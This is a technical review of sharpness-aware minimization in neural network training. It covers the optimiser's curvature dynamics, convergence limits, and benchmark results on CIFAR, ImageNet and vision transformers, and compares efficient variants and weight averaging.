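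The earlier two-weight loss, (10x² + y²)/2, shows why a bounce can last only along the most sharply curved direction, here x. With the same η and ρ, a bounce along y would have a width of about 0.0013. The gradient there is so short that dividing by its length greatly magnifies any component along x, and one SAM step enlarges a slight displacement along x about 195 times. During a bounce along x, by contrast, each step shrinks a displacement along y by 6.5%.

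Bartlett and colleagues point out that this cycle does not solve the min-max problem from which Foret and colleagues derived SAM, even for a simple quadratic loss, where the solution is the minimum itself.

### Drift along a valley floor

A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so the bounce cannot lead anywhere flatter. In a large network, the curvature varies among the many settings of the weights that fit the training data. A simple model is a valley whose sides change in steepness along its length:

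L(x, y) = a(y) x² / 2

The valley floor is the line x = 0, where the loss is zero for every y, and a(y) is the curvature across the valley. The gradient is a(y)x across the valley and a′(y)x²/2 along it. As plain gradient descent brings x to zero, the slope along the valley shrinks faster than x, so y stops changing.

Near the floor, the gradient points almost straight across the valley, so SAM's perturbed point lies at a distance of |x| + ρ from the floor. The slope along the valley at that point is

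a′(y) (|x| + ρ)² / 2

This approaches a′(y)ρ²/2 as x goes to zero, so SAM keeps pushing y towards lower curvature after the plain gradient has vanished. The bounce strengthens the push by a factor of 4/(2 − ηa)², which is 1.78 when ηa = 0.5.

Suppose a(y) = 10y and training starts at x = 0.1 and y = 1, again with η = ρ = 0.05. Plain gradient descent lowers y by about 0.003 in total, while SAM lowers it by about 0.001 at every step. After roughly 530 steps, SAM has reduced the curvature from 10 to 5.

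Bartlett and colleagues derived the same behaviour for general smooth losses. Once the weights are bouncing along the steepest direction, a SAM step has a large component that continues the bounce and a much smaller one that moves down the gradient of λ_max. The rest of the step is negligible if the third derivative of the loss changes slowly. The gradient of λ_max is a third derivative of the loss, which normally takes a lot of computation, but SAM follows it using only two ordinary gradients.

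In *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, Si and Yun (2023) plotted this drift for the function (xy − 1)². Its minima form the curve xy = 1. The curvature across this curve is 2(x² + y²), which falls from 8.5 at (2, 0.5) to 4 at (1, 1). In their plot, gradient descent stops where it first reaches the curve, while SAM continues along it to (1, 1).

### Why a fixed radius prevents exact convergence

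Si and Yun explain the bounce by showing that SAM takes the same steps as gradient descent on a second loss. For the one-weight example, this loss is λw²/2 + λρ|w|, which has a kink at zero. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate keeps jumping across the kink, but lowering the learning rate shrinks the jumps.

They proved a matching result for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. If SAM uses exact gradients and a learning rate η roughly proportional to 1/T, where T is the planned number of steps, the lowest loss it reaches is within about 1/T² of the minimum. This agrees with the bounce formula, where the width is proportional to η when η is small, so the remaining loss is proportional to η².

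With mini-batches or a non-convex loss, the guarantees contain a term of order ρ² that does not disappear with more training. Si and Yun constructed examples, some for the usual version of SAM, in which an error of this size remains. These are worst cases, so they do not show how far from a minimum SAM stops in a typical network.

*Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Adly and Le, 2026) shows that, for a quadratic loss with curvature λ and a learning rate of 1/λ, the length of the gradient settles at exactly λρ instead of reaching zero. With λ = 10 and a perturbation radius ρ of 0.05, that length is 0.5. The paper also proves that the gradient goes to zero if the perturbation is capped so that it becomes proportional to the gradient near a minimum.

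A capped method reduced the gradient to 10⁻⁸ on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a long curved valley. It took 174,433 gradient evaluations, compared with 87,228 for gradient descent. Ordinary SAM still had a gradient of 0.003 after 800,001 evaluations.

However, a perturbation that shrinks to zero also removes the drift. If the perturbation is proportional to x, the slope along the valley at the perturbed point is proportional to x², as in gradient descent. In Si and Yun's plot, a version of SAM with a perturbation proportional to the gradient stops near where gradient descent stops. Lowering the learning rate also narrows the bounce, but it reduces the drift per step by about the same factor.

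### Largest eigenvalue or trace

Wen and colleagues showed that the drift reduces λ_max when SAM uses full-batch gradients, which are computed from all the training data. They assumed that the minima form a smooth connected surface and that η and ρ are very small. SAM first follows ordinary gradient descent until it is near the surface, which takes on the order of ln(1/ρ)/η steps. It then moves along the surface in the direction that lowers λ_max fastest, on a time scale of 1/(ηρ²) steps. For η = ρ = 0.05, these are about 60 and 8,000 steps, ignoring constants that depend on the loss.

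The second-order term that Foret and colleagues dropped affects which minima SAM favours. An optimiser that exactly minimised L(w + ε̂), the loss after a move of length ρ along the gradient, would favour minima whose smallest non-zero Hessian eigenvalue is low, however high the curvature in other directions. This is because, close to the surface of minima, that loss is lowest where the gradient points in the direction of least curvature. Without the second-order term, repeated steps instead turn the gradient towards the direction of greatest curvature, as in the bounce. Replacing the worst perturbation with the gradient direction and dropping the second-order term would each be misleading on its own, but together they restore the original objective's preference for a low λ_max.

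When each step uses a single training example, SAM instead lowers the trace of the Hessian. If a network with a single output fits an example exactly, that example's loss curves in only one direction, so its gradient points along that direction. Each SAM step therefore pushes towards lower curvature for the example it uses, and the average of these curvatures over the training set is the trace.

The two versions can therefore favour different minima. Of the two compared earlier, full-batch SAM favours the one with curvatures of 60 and 60, and single-example SAM the one with curvatures of 100 and 0. Wen and colleagues confirmed this difference on a loss with four weights.

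Neither theorem covers ordinary training with mini-batches of several examples, a case Wen and colleagues left open. Each mini-batch has its own steepest direction, and in general no single point makes every mini-batch's gradient line up with that direction.

### Why smaller groups of examples help

When each group of m training examples has its own perturbation, SAM targets m-sharpness, which can be written as

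average over groups S of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_S(w + ε) − L_S(w) ]

Here L_S is the average loss over group S. If m is the size of the whole training set, this is the sharpness in the original objective. When eight processors split a batch of 256 and each computes its own perturbation, m is 32.

When Foret and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different values of m, smaller values tended to give lower test error. Sharpness measured with a smaller m also predicted generalisation gaps better. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* reports a related effect of batch size, in which a larger ρ lowered λ_max with both small and large batches but raised test accuracy only with small ones. A lower λ_max therefore does not guarantee higher test accuracy.

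The difference arises partly because gradients can cancel within a group. To first order, a group's sharpness is ρ times the length of its average gradient. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, their average gradient is zero, so their joint sharpness is also zero, but each example has a sharpness of ρ on its own.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied the consequences in a diagonal linear network, a model simple enough to solve. The network multiplies each input xᵢ by a coefficient bᵢ and adds the results. Each coefficient is the product of two trainable weights, bᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. If there are more coefficients than training examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the starting weights influence which set training finds.

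Gradient descent with very small steps leaves the imbalance uᵢ² − vᵢ² unchanged, and this imbalance affects which solution training finds. A coefficient changes at a speed proportional to uᵢ² + vᵢ². If the imbalances are large and equal, all coefficients respond at similar speeds, and training finds a solution with a small sum of squares, which spreads the weight over many inputs. If the imbalances are small, coefficients that are already large change fastest, and training finds a solution with a small sum of absolute values. This solution tends to be sparse, using only a few inputs, and it predicts better when only a few inputs matter.

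SAM shrinks the imbalance during training. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to bᵢ. The perturbation, which in this analysis is ρ times the gradient without division by its length, adds ρgᵢvᵢ to uᵢ and ρgᵢuᵢ to vᵢ. Substituting these into the update gives, to first order in ρ,

rate of change of (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) ≈ −2ρ Gᵢ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²)

For full-batch SAM, Gᵢ is the square of the average slope over the training examples. For single-example SAM, it is the average of the squared slopes, which is never smaller. With slopes of 1 and −1, Gᵢ is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Single-example SAM therefore acts more strongly, as if training had started with a smaller imbalance, and it favours sparser solutions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest this may be why SAM generalises better with small m. The model is linear in its inputs and its data contain no noise, so the result does not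 show that the same mechanism operates in a ResNet.

### Switching to SAM late in training

Measurements on real networks confirm that SAM lowers curvature. Foret and colleagues trained a WideResNet-40-10 on CIFAR-10. They left out batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's signals, because it makes the Hessian hard to interpret. At the end of training, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the fifth largest was 11.4 without SAM and 2.6 with it, so the most sharply curved direction also stood out less from the others.

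In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked which part of training produces this effect. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SGD and switched to SAM at different points, keeping the initial weights, the order of the mini-batches and all other settings the same. In one experiment, they trained a WideResNet-16-8 on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 175 epochs and then with SAM for the last 25. Its test error was nearly the same as that of a network trained with SAM for all 200 epochs.

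Even one to five epochs of SAM at the end of training were enough for this network, and λ_max fell about as far as with SAM throughout. Training for 195 epochs with SGD and then five with SAM takes about as much computation as 205 epochs of SGD, while 200 epochs of SAM take as much as 400. The pattern also held for a VGG-16, a ResNet-20 and a WideResNet-28-10, and for the test performance of small vision transformers that switched from Adam to SAM. Researchers have since tried late SAM in language model training.

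The reverse order worked poorly. Networks that used SAM for the first 80% of training and SGD for the rest had clearly higher test error than networks trained with SAM throughout. Varying the radius of the SAM phase from 0.02 to 0.2 made no significant difference.

A separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues, using small fully connected networks and full-batch gradients, shows how the flatness is lost. The learning rate was 0.01, so the stability limit for gradient descent, 2/η, was 200. When they trained with SAM throughout, λ_max settled far below 200. When they switched to gradient descent after 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps, λ_max rose quickly and then hovered around 200. *SAM operates far from home* (Agarwala and Dauphin, 2023) describes SAM's control of large eigenvalues as an effect of the training dynamics that can be strong at any stage. The switching experiments are compatible with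 that, but they show that the effect does not persist after SAM is stopped.

The diagonal network probably does not fully explain these results. In that network, SAM acts through the errors on individual examples, so its influence is greatest early in training and fades as the network fits the data.

Slow drift may not be a complete explanation either. The WideResNets finished with a learning rate of 0.004, and with ρ = 0.05 the time scale 1/(ηρ²) is 100,000 steps. Momentum of 0.9 raises the effective learning rate about tenfold, which shortens the time scale to about 10,000 steps, but five epochs of CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 contain fewer than 2,000. The comparison is rough because the time scale omits constants that could be large in a real network.

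Zhou and colleagues left out the usual final cut in the learning rate because the learning rate itself affects sharpness. But SAM might need more epochs if it starts after that cut.

### How radius, learning rate and batch size limit sharpness

Zhou and colleagues explain the speed of the change by linear stability, which asks whether an optimiser stays near a minimum after a small disturbance. They analysed a simplified SAM whose perturbation is ρ times the gradient, without division by its length. For the one-weight loss, a step of this version is

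w ← [ 1 − ηλ(1 + ρλ) ] w

The weight returns to the minimum only if λ(1 + ρλ) is below 2/η. With η = 0.05, gradient descent can stay at minima with curvature up to 40. If ρ is also 0.05, simplified SAM can stay only at minima with curvature below 20. If gradient descent has ended at a minimum with curvature 30, switching to SAM makes that minimum unstable, and the weight moves away exponentially fast.

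Mini-batches add noise, which tightens the limit further. Let S be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian at a minimum, B the batch size, and γ a constant for how strongly the gradient noise aligns with the steep directions. Zhou and colleagues proved that simplified SAM can remain at the minimum only if

S (1 + ργ′S) ≤ B / (η²γ), where γ′ = ργ/B

Setting ρ to zero gives the corresponding limit for SGD. Solving the inequality for S shows that the ratio of the two limits depends only on ρ/η:

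| ρ/η | Limit on √S with SAM, as a share of the SGD limit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1 | 79% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 100 | 10% |

A larger radius, a higher learning rate or a smaller batch therefore forces the weights into flatter regions. At fixed η and ρ, quadrupling the batch size doubles the permitted √S for both methods. The values of ρ here are not comparable with the usual setting of 0.05, because ordinary SAM divides the gradient by its length. When the gradient is short, the same ρ produces a much larger perturbation in ordinary SAM.

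Earlier experiments had found that SGD tends to end close to the highest curvature at which it is stable. Switching to SAM lowers this limit, so the SGD solution becomes unstable. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the training loss rose exponentially after the switch and then fell again. The loss showed no barrier along the straight line between the SGD solution and the later SAM solution, so both lay in the same basin, and the curvature along the line was lower at the SAM end. They suggest that the sides of the basin become less steep higher up, which lets the weights leave its sharp bottom without leaving the basin.

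The stability limit rules out sharp minima but does not predict which of the remaining ones SAM will reach. The proof assumes squared loss and the simplified perturbation, although late switching also worked in separate experiments with each of these assumptions. The proof also assumes that the two gradients in a step come from independent mini-batches. Ordinary SAM computes both from the same mini-batch, so the analysis leaves out the benefit of small m that Foret and colleagues observed.

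## Image classifiers: the first reported gains

The argument for using SAM is that it lowers test error, and the first large set of measurements came from image classification. Foret and colleagues took networks and training recipes that other researchers had already refined and replaced the optimiser with SAM. Test error fell by between a few tenths of a percentage point and about five points. The reductions were largest where ordinary training overfitted, fitting the training images closely at the expense of new ones.

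### CIFAR: baselines with twice the epochs

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Foret and colleagues gave ordinary SGD several advantages. They chose the learning rate and weight decay by a grid search before adding SAM. They also trained each SGD network for both the standard number of epochs and twice that number, and reported the better result. For SAM they tuned only the radius ρ, using a held-out tenth of the training images. They ran every condition five times, each time with new starting weights and a new order of the data.

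The table gives their mean test errors on CIFAR-100. Basic augmentation randomly flips and shifts the training images, and AutoAugment adds stronger distortions. ShakeDrop randomly disturbs the network's internal signals during training to limit overfitting.

| Network | Augmentation | Error with SGD | Error with SAM | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, 200 epochs | Basic | 18.8% | 16.5% | 2.3 |
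| WideResNet-28-10, 200 epochs | AutoAugment | 15.8% | 13.6% | 2.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1,800 epochs | AutoAugment | 16.1% | 12.8% | 3.3 |
| PyramidNet | Basic | 19.7% | 14.6% | 5.1 |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | Basic | 14.5% | 13.3% | 1.2 |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | AutoAugment | 10.6% | 10.3% | 0.3 |

For PyramidNet, SAM's gains overlap with those from other ways of limiting overfitting. SAM alone reached about the same error as ShakeDrop alone (14.6% and 14.5%), and the two together reached 13.3%. With AutoAugment added to ShakeDrop, SAM lowered the error by only 0.3 points. That difference is probably real, since each mean had a 95% confidence interval of ±0.1, but it is small given that SAM doubles the computation per step. The WideResNet, by contrast, gained as much from SAM with AutoAugment as without it.

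With AutoAugment, the WideResNet had a lower error after 200 epochs of SAM than after 1,800 epochs of SGD. Its error under SGD was slightly higher in the 1,800-epoch setting than in the 200-epoch one, while under SAM it fell from 13.6% to 12.8%.

Splitting each batch across eight GPUs also helped SAM. Each GPU computed its own perturbation from its 32 examples (m = 32), so a replication that computes a single perturbation for the whole batch may find smaller gains.

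In *SAMPa*, Xie, Pethick and Cevher (2024) compared SAM with SGD at matched compute, using 200 epochs for SAM and 400 for SGD. They trained five networks six times each and used held-out images to decide which checkpoint to test. On average, SAM raised accuracy from 95.52% to 95.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.92% to 78.90% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain was 1.8 points for WideResNet-28-10 but 0.5 for WideResNet-28-2, which has the same depth and a fifth of the width. For VGG19 it was 0.1, well within the variation between runs.

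### ImageNet at equal computation

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Foret and colleagues used it to train convolutional networks called ResNets, with 50, 101 and 152 layers, for 100, 200 and 400 epochs. The most striking result is for ResNet-152, which had an error of 20.3% after 200 epochs of ordinary training and 18.4% after 400 epochs with SAM. SAM takes about twice the computation per epoch, so the SAM network had about four times the computation in total.

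Pairing each SAM run with an ordinary run of twice the length gives a fairer comparison:

| Network | Ordinary, 200 epochs | SAM, 100 epochs | Ordinary, 400 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.9% | 20.2% | 22.3% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 19.2% | 20.9% | 18.5% |

On the smaller budget, training ResNet-50 for longer without SAM would have worked as well as SAM or slightly better for the same computation. The two deeper networks gained 0.7 and 1.1 points from SAM on that budget. On the larger budget, SAM should be compared with the better of the two ordinary runs, because a user can choose the shorter run if longer training makes the network worse. SAM's advantage over that run was 0.9, 1.5 and 1.8 points for the three networks, in order of depth. Nearly all of the well-known ResNet-152 gain therefore remains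 when the computation is equal.

Extending ordinary training from 200 to 400 epochs left ResNet-50's error unchanged and raised the error of ResNet-101 by 1.4 points and of ResNet-152 by 0.6. With SAM, the error of all three kept falling up to 400 epochs. Once a network fits its training images closely, further ordinary steps mostly fit the peculiarities of those images. SAM keeps taking gradients at points of higher loss, which makes such a close fit harder to reach. This reasoning is also consistent with the much larger gains that Foret and colleagues found on training data with wrong labels.

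This also limits what we can conclude from the comparison. The ImageNet recipe used simple cropping and label smoothing, which softens the target probabilities, but no strong augmentation. A recipe that kept improving for 400 epochs would have left less room for SAM to improve accuracy.

### Fine-tuning EfficientNets

Fine-tuning takes a network already trained on a large dataset and trains it further on a smaller one. Foret and colleagues fine-tuned EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet and additional unlabelled images. SAM lowered its error from 5.80% to 4.82% on a dataset of aircraft models and from 4.07% to 3.92% on CIFAR-100.

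On ImageNet itself, the error fell from 11.8% to 11.39%. The baseline matches the published error of the downloaded network, but the SAM version was trained for ten more epochs, which may explain some of the improvement. Foret and colleagues describe doubling the baseline's training only for CIFAR. The fine-tuning results therefore do not measure what SAM adds at equal computation.

The choice of radius, ρ, can greatly affect the gain. For the smaller EfficientNet-b7 on a dataset of car models, the error was 5.94% without SAM, 5.57% with the default ρ of 0.05 and 5.18% with the best ρ, so about half of the gain came from tuning. On CIFAR-10, the default was as good as the best value.

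### Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers

The largest ImageNet gains came from networks without convolutions. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern has the same meaning wherever it appears. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and combines information across them using attention, a learned weighting of how much each patch draws on every other. An MLP-Mixer also works on patches but combines information across them with fully connected layers. Both have to learn from data much of what a convolution assumes, and they overfit more easily than convolutional networks.

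In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) trained both kinds of model from scratch on ImageNet. They first tuned the learning rate, weight decay and dropout, then added SAM without changing anything else. They repeated the experiment with strong augmentation, which combined random distortions with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. In the model names, B stands for the base size and 16 for the patch width in pixels.

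| Accuracy on ImageNet | Ordinary | SAM | Strong augmentation | Strong augmentation and SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.5% | 79.3% | 78.8% | 78.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6% | 79.9% | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 66.4% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 78.1% |

With SAM, ViT-B/16 went from 3.9 points behind ResNet-152 to 0.6 points ahead. Models with less built-in structure gained more. The Mixer gained 11.0 points, the transformer 5.3, a hybrid that feeds ResNet-50 features into a transformer 2.7, and the ResNet 0.8. The choice of base optimiser also mattered less with SAM. ViT-B/16 reached 71.5% with SGD and 74.6% with Adam, and adding SAM raised these to 79.1% and 79.9%.

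The improvement was larger still on images corrupted by noise, blur or simulated weather, where ViT-B/16 rose from 46.6% to 56.5%.

Strong augmentation alone produced most of the same improvement on clean images. Adding SAM to it gained a further 1.9 points for the transformer, 1.6 for the Mixer and 0.1 for the ResNet. Augmentation needs no second gradient, so it is the better first step for most users. SAM is still worth considering afterwards, or for data where nobody knows which distortions leave the label unchanged.

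More training data had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues trained the networks on parts of ImageNet and also pretrained them on the much larger ImageNet-21k. They used SAM for that pretraining, then fine-tuned on ImageNet without it.

| Gain from SAM (points) | 1/10 of ImageNet | 1/4 | 1/2 | All | ImageNet-21k pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
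| ViT-B/16 | 13.3 | 14.4 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |

From a quarter of ImageNet upwards, the gain shrinks steadily in every row. Chen and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

They also measured curvature in ViT-B/16 using λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. SAM lowered λ_max from 739 to 21, which fits the flat-minimum hypothesis. Strong augmentation raised it to 1,659 yet brought almost the same accuracy as SAM, so a low λ_max is not necessary for good generalisation. Both methods improved average flatness, measured by the training loss after random changes to the weights. This loss fell from 6.66 to 0.96 with SAM and to 1.23 with augmentation.

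This evidence doesn't compare the methods at equal computation, because the SAM runs had as many epochs as the ordinary runs and so used about twice as much. A more efficient version of SAM, which Chen's co-authors on a later paper helped to develop, removes most of that difference.

### Taking the extra gradient less often

Liu, Mai and colleagues (2022) reported in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that a training epoch of ViT-B/16 took 59.7 seconds with AdamW and 103.1 seconds with SAM, which is 73% longer. To save time, they tried using SAM at every fifth step and AdamW in between. This cut the time to 68.6 seconds, but accuracy dropped from 79.8% to 75.7%, one percentage point above AdamW alone. The AdamW steps may have undone the effect of the SAM steps, as gradient descent does when training switches back to it from SAM.

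Their method, LookSAM, keeps part of the last SAM gradient and reuses it. The SAM gradient g_SAM has one component along the plain gradient g and one perpendicular to it. The parallel component mostly lowers the loss, and every ordinary step supplies it anyway. Liu and colleagues credit the perpendicular component, g_v, with steering the weights towards flatter regions, and they found that it changes much more slowly from step to step than g or g_SAM. With k = 5, LookSAM works as follows:

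1. At every fifth step, compute g and g_SAM as usual and update the weights with g_SAM.
2. Subtract from g_SAM its component along g, and store the remainder as g_v.
3. At each of the next four steps, compute only the plain gradient g for the new mini-batch.
4. Rescale the stored g_v to the length of g, multiply it by a constant α, add it to g and update the weights with the sum.

In the earlier two-weight example, g was (1, 1) and g_SAM was about (1.71, 1.07). The component of g_SAM along g is (1.39, 1.39), which leaves g_v = (0.32, −0.32). Rescaled to the length of g, this becomes (1, −1). With α = 0.7 and an unchanged g, the next update would use (1.7, 0.3). It would move the weights about as far as SAM does in the steep direction but much less far in the gentle one. LookSAM needs less computation than SAM, but its step can differ from SAM's because the rescaling can make the perpendicular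 part much stronger. It also adds two settings, k and α.

| Network | AdamW | SAM at every fifth step | LookSAM, k = 5 | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7%, 59.7 s | 75.7%, 68.6 s | 79.8%, 70.5 s | 79.8%, 103.1 s |
| ViT-B/32 | 68.7%, 21.8 s | 69.8%, 24.7 s | 72.6%, 26.3 s | 72.8%, 38.5 s |
| ViT-S/16 | 74.9%, 24.1 s | 75.5%, 28.3 s | 77.6%, 30.1 s | 77.6%, 44.9 s |
| ViT-S/32 | 68.1%, 18.2 s | 68.7%, 18.5 s | 68.8%, 19.8 s | 68.9%, 25.7 s |

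The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and seconds per epoch. LookSAM's accuracy was within 0.2 points of SAM's in every row. For ViT-B/16, it was 5.1 points more accurate than AdamW and took 18% more time, so extra computation can hardly explain the transformer's improvement. With k = 10, accuracy fell to 78.7% and time to 67.1 seconds per epoch, a saving too small to justify the lost accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, applying SAM only at every fifth step achieved most of full SAM's gain over SGD. WideResNet-28-10 reached 81.7% accuracy with SGD, 83.8% with SAM at every fifth step, and 84.4% with either LookSAM or full SAM. Convolutional networks seem to depend less on the gradient component that LookSAM reuses between SAM steps.

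Liu and colleagues also tested SAM on the loss of accuracy with large batches, the problem that had led Keskar and colleagues to study sharpness. Their base optimiser was LAMB, a relative of AdamW designed for large batches. As the batch for ViT-B/16 grew from 4,096 to 32,768 images, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 72.4% with LAMB alone and from 78.6% to 75.1% with SAM. SAM improved accuracy at every batch size but did not prevent the drop, and its advantage over LAMB alone shrank from 4.0 to 2.7 points. With LookSAM and a separate perturbation scale for each layer, accuracy still fell from 80.3% to 77.1%, but the advantage over LAMB alone shrank less, from 5.7 to 4.7 points.

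AE-SAM, from *An Adaptive Policy to Employ Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), replaces the fixed interval with a test. It takes a SAM step when the gradient norm indicates that the loss is locally sharp, and an ordinary step otherwise. With a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues got 94.46% accuracy for AE-SAM and 94.26% for SAM. They report 91.42% for LookSAM, which is below SGD and far from the results of Liu and colleagues. The untuned settings may explain this discrepancy. Full SAM beat SGD by just 0.06 points on this network, so it is poorly suited to ranking the variants.

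Switching to SAM late in training is a simpler way to save computation. Wang and colleagues also saw little difference between using SAM throughout training and using it only after epoch 160 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

### Computing the two gradients in parallel

SAMPa, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, keeps both gradients but computes them at the same time. To make this possible, it bases the perturbation on a gradient from a nearby point that is available a step earlier, namely a prediction of where the weights are about to go. Each step starts with weights w, a mini-batch and a gradient g for that mini-batch left over from the previous step:

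1. Compute the perturbed point w + ρ g/‖g‖ and the predicted next position w − η g.
2. On one GPU, compute the gradient at the perturbed point for the current mini-batch. On a second GPU, compute the gradient at the predicted position for the next mini-batch.
3. Update w with a weighted average of the two, with 80% of the weight on the gradient from the perturbed point.
4. Keep the gradient from the predicted position as g for the next step.

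The method works only if the leftover gradient is similar to the one it replaces. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the two gradients stayed above 0.99 throughout training (1 means identical directions).

Step 2 must use the right mini-batch for each gradient. When Xie and colleagues computed the two gradients of ordinary SAM on different mini-batches, ResNet-56's accuracy fell to 93.97%, below the 94.20% it reached with SGD. Two other networks also did worse than with SGD. These results are a problem for any theory of SAM that treats the two mini-batches as independent, including the stability analysis by Zhou and colleagues.

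An epoch took 18.81 seconds with SAM on one GPU and 10.94 seconds with SAMPa on two, so SAMPa used slightly more GPU time in total, about 21.9 seconds. Because SAMPa shortens training time without reducing computation, it does not change the outcome of a comparison at equal compute.

The second GPU could instead have taken half of each batch, as in ordinary parallel training. That saved little or no time in this test, because a batch of 64 images took almost as long as a batch of 128. A batch of 4,096 images took more than twice as long as one of 2,048, so the ordinary split should work well for large batches, and SAMPa has less of an advantage there.

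SAMPa was slightly more accurate than SAM. Its average accuracy over the five CIFAR networks was 95.99% on CIFAR-10 (SAM 95.81%) and 79.22% on CIFAR-100 (SAM 78.90%). On ImageNet its accuracy was 77.44% (SAM 77.25%). The improvement comes from the mixing in step 3 and the larger radius used with it. Without them, the two methods were practically equal. Mixing the plain and SAM gradients without parallel computation, as Zhao and colleagues had done, gave almost the same accuracy as SAMPa for ResNet-56 (94.57%, compared with 94.62%).

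In *Momentum-SAM*, Becker, Altrock and Risse (2024) avoid computing the first gradient by perturbing the weights along the momentum vector, which the optimiser already stores. Each step needs only one new gradient, and its time and memory use stay close to those of SGD or Adam.

### Comparisons from 2026

New versions of SAM still appear with tables that include SGD and ordinary SAM, so they also serve as replications. Wang and colleagues ran three seeds per method and either tuned each method's settings or took the recommended ones. These are their accuracies for SGD and SAM:

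| Network and data | SGD | SAM | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.31% | 80.17% | 1.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.55% | 83.42% | 1.9 |
| PyramidNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 81.88% | 84.46% | 2.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.02% | 76.70% | 0.7 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 77.81% | 78.54% | 0.7 |

The gains are close to those reported in 2020. They also hold for fine-tuning, where SAM raised the accuracy of a pretrained ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 from 88.31% to 89.34% with the same number of steps as SGD.

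The ImageNet baselines are not strong, however. In 2020, Foret and colleagues reached 77.1% with ResNet-50 and 78.8% with ResNet-101 after 100 epochs of ordinary training, both higher than the SAM results in the table. The recipes differ, so this is not direct evidence against SAM, but the choice of recipe changed accuracy by about a point, more than SAM did.

The variants of SAM differ even less from one another. On ResNet-50, four earlier variants scored between 76.68% and 77.02%, compared with 76.70% for SAM. The best of the four was ESAM, which is designed to need less computation. It perturbs a random part of the weights and uses only some of the examples in each mini-batch. Xie and colleagues found that ESAM was no faster than SAM when they included the time spent selecting examples.

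Fu and colleagues describe SAM as highly sensitive to its radius, ρ, a practical difficulty that such tables don't show. Searching over ρ multiplies the training computation by the number of values tried. For a ResNet-50, where SAM brings around 0.7 points, a search over six values takes as much computation as twelve ordinary runs. That computation could also be used for a better training recipe or a larger network.

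Wang and colleagues compared SAM with SGD and with other versions of SAM, but not with weight averaging, which also tends to find flat regions and needs no second gradient.

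## SAM against weight averaging on 42 tasks

Weight averaging is the most obvious alternative to SAM. It averages the weights from several points in an ordinary training run and uses the result as the final network. If averaging alone lowers test error as much as SAM does, SAM's extra computation is unnecessary.

### Two kinds of average

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA), an equal mean of late checkpoints. They typically trained a network for about 75% of the usual number of epochs, then continued at a fairly high constant learning rate and added the weights to the mean once per epoch:

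w_SWA ← (n w_SWA + w) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of checkpoints already in the mean. A cyclical learning rate, which falls and then jumps back up, also works. Weight averaging is older than deep learning, and *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces it to Ruppert (1988) and Polyak (1990).

An exponential moving average (EMA) gives more weight to recent steps:

w_EMA ← α w_EMA + (1 − α) w

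The decay α sets how far back the average reaches, roughly 100 steps for α = 0.99 and 500 for α = 0.998. In their standard forms, neither average feeds back into training.

SWA adds little computation, because it takes one weighted sum of two sets of weights per epoch, and each of the hundreds of ordinary steps in that epoch already includes a similar operation. The second copy of the weights takes about 90 MB for a ResNet-50, according to Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*. They updated their EMA only every 16 steps and saw no difference from updating it at every step. The one complication is that batch normalisation stores statistics of each layer's signals, and these do not fit the averaged weights, so SWA recomputes them with one pass over the training data at the end.

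### Why the average lies nearer the middle

At a constant learning rate, gradient noise keeps the weights moving around a minimum. Suppose the noise displaces each of d weights by about σ. When d is large, almost every checkpoint is then about σ√d from the minimum. Averaging n independent checkpoints reduces the displacement to about σ/√n per weight, so the mean is only about σ√(d/n) from the minimum. On a quadratic loss, averaging 25 such checkpoints divides the excess loss by 25. Successive checkpoints in a real run are not independent, so the benefit is smaller.

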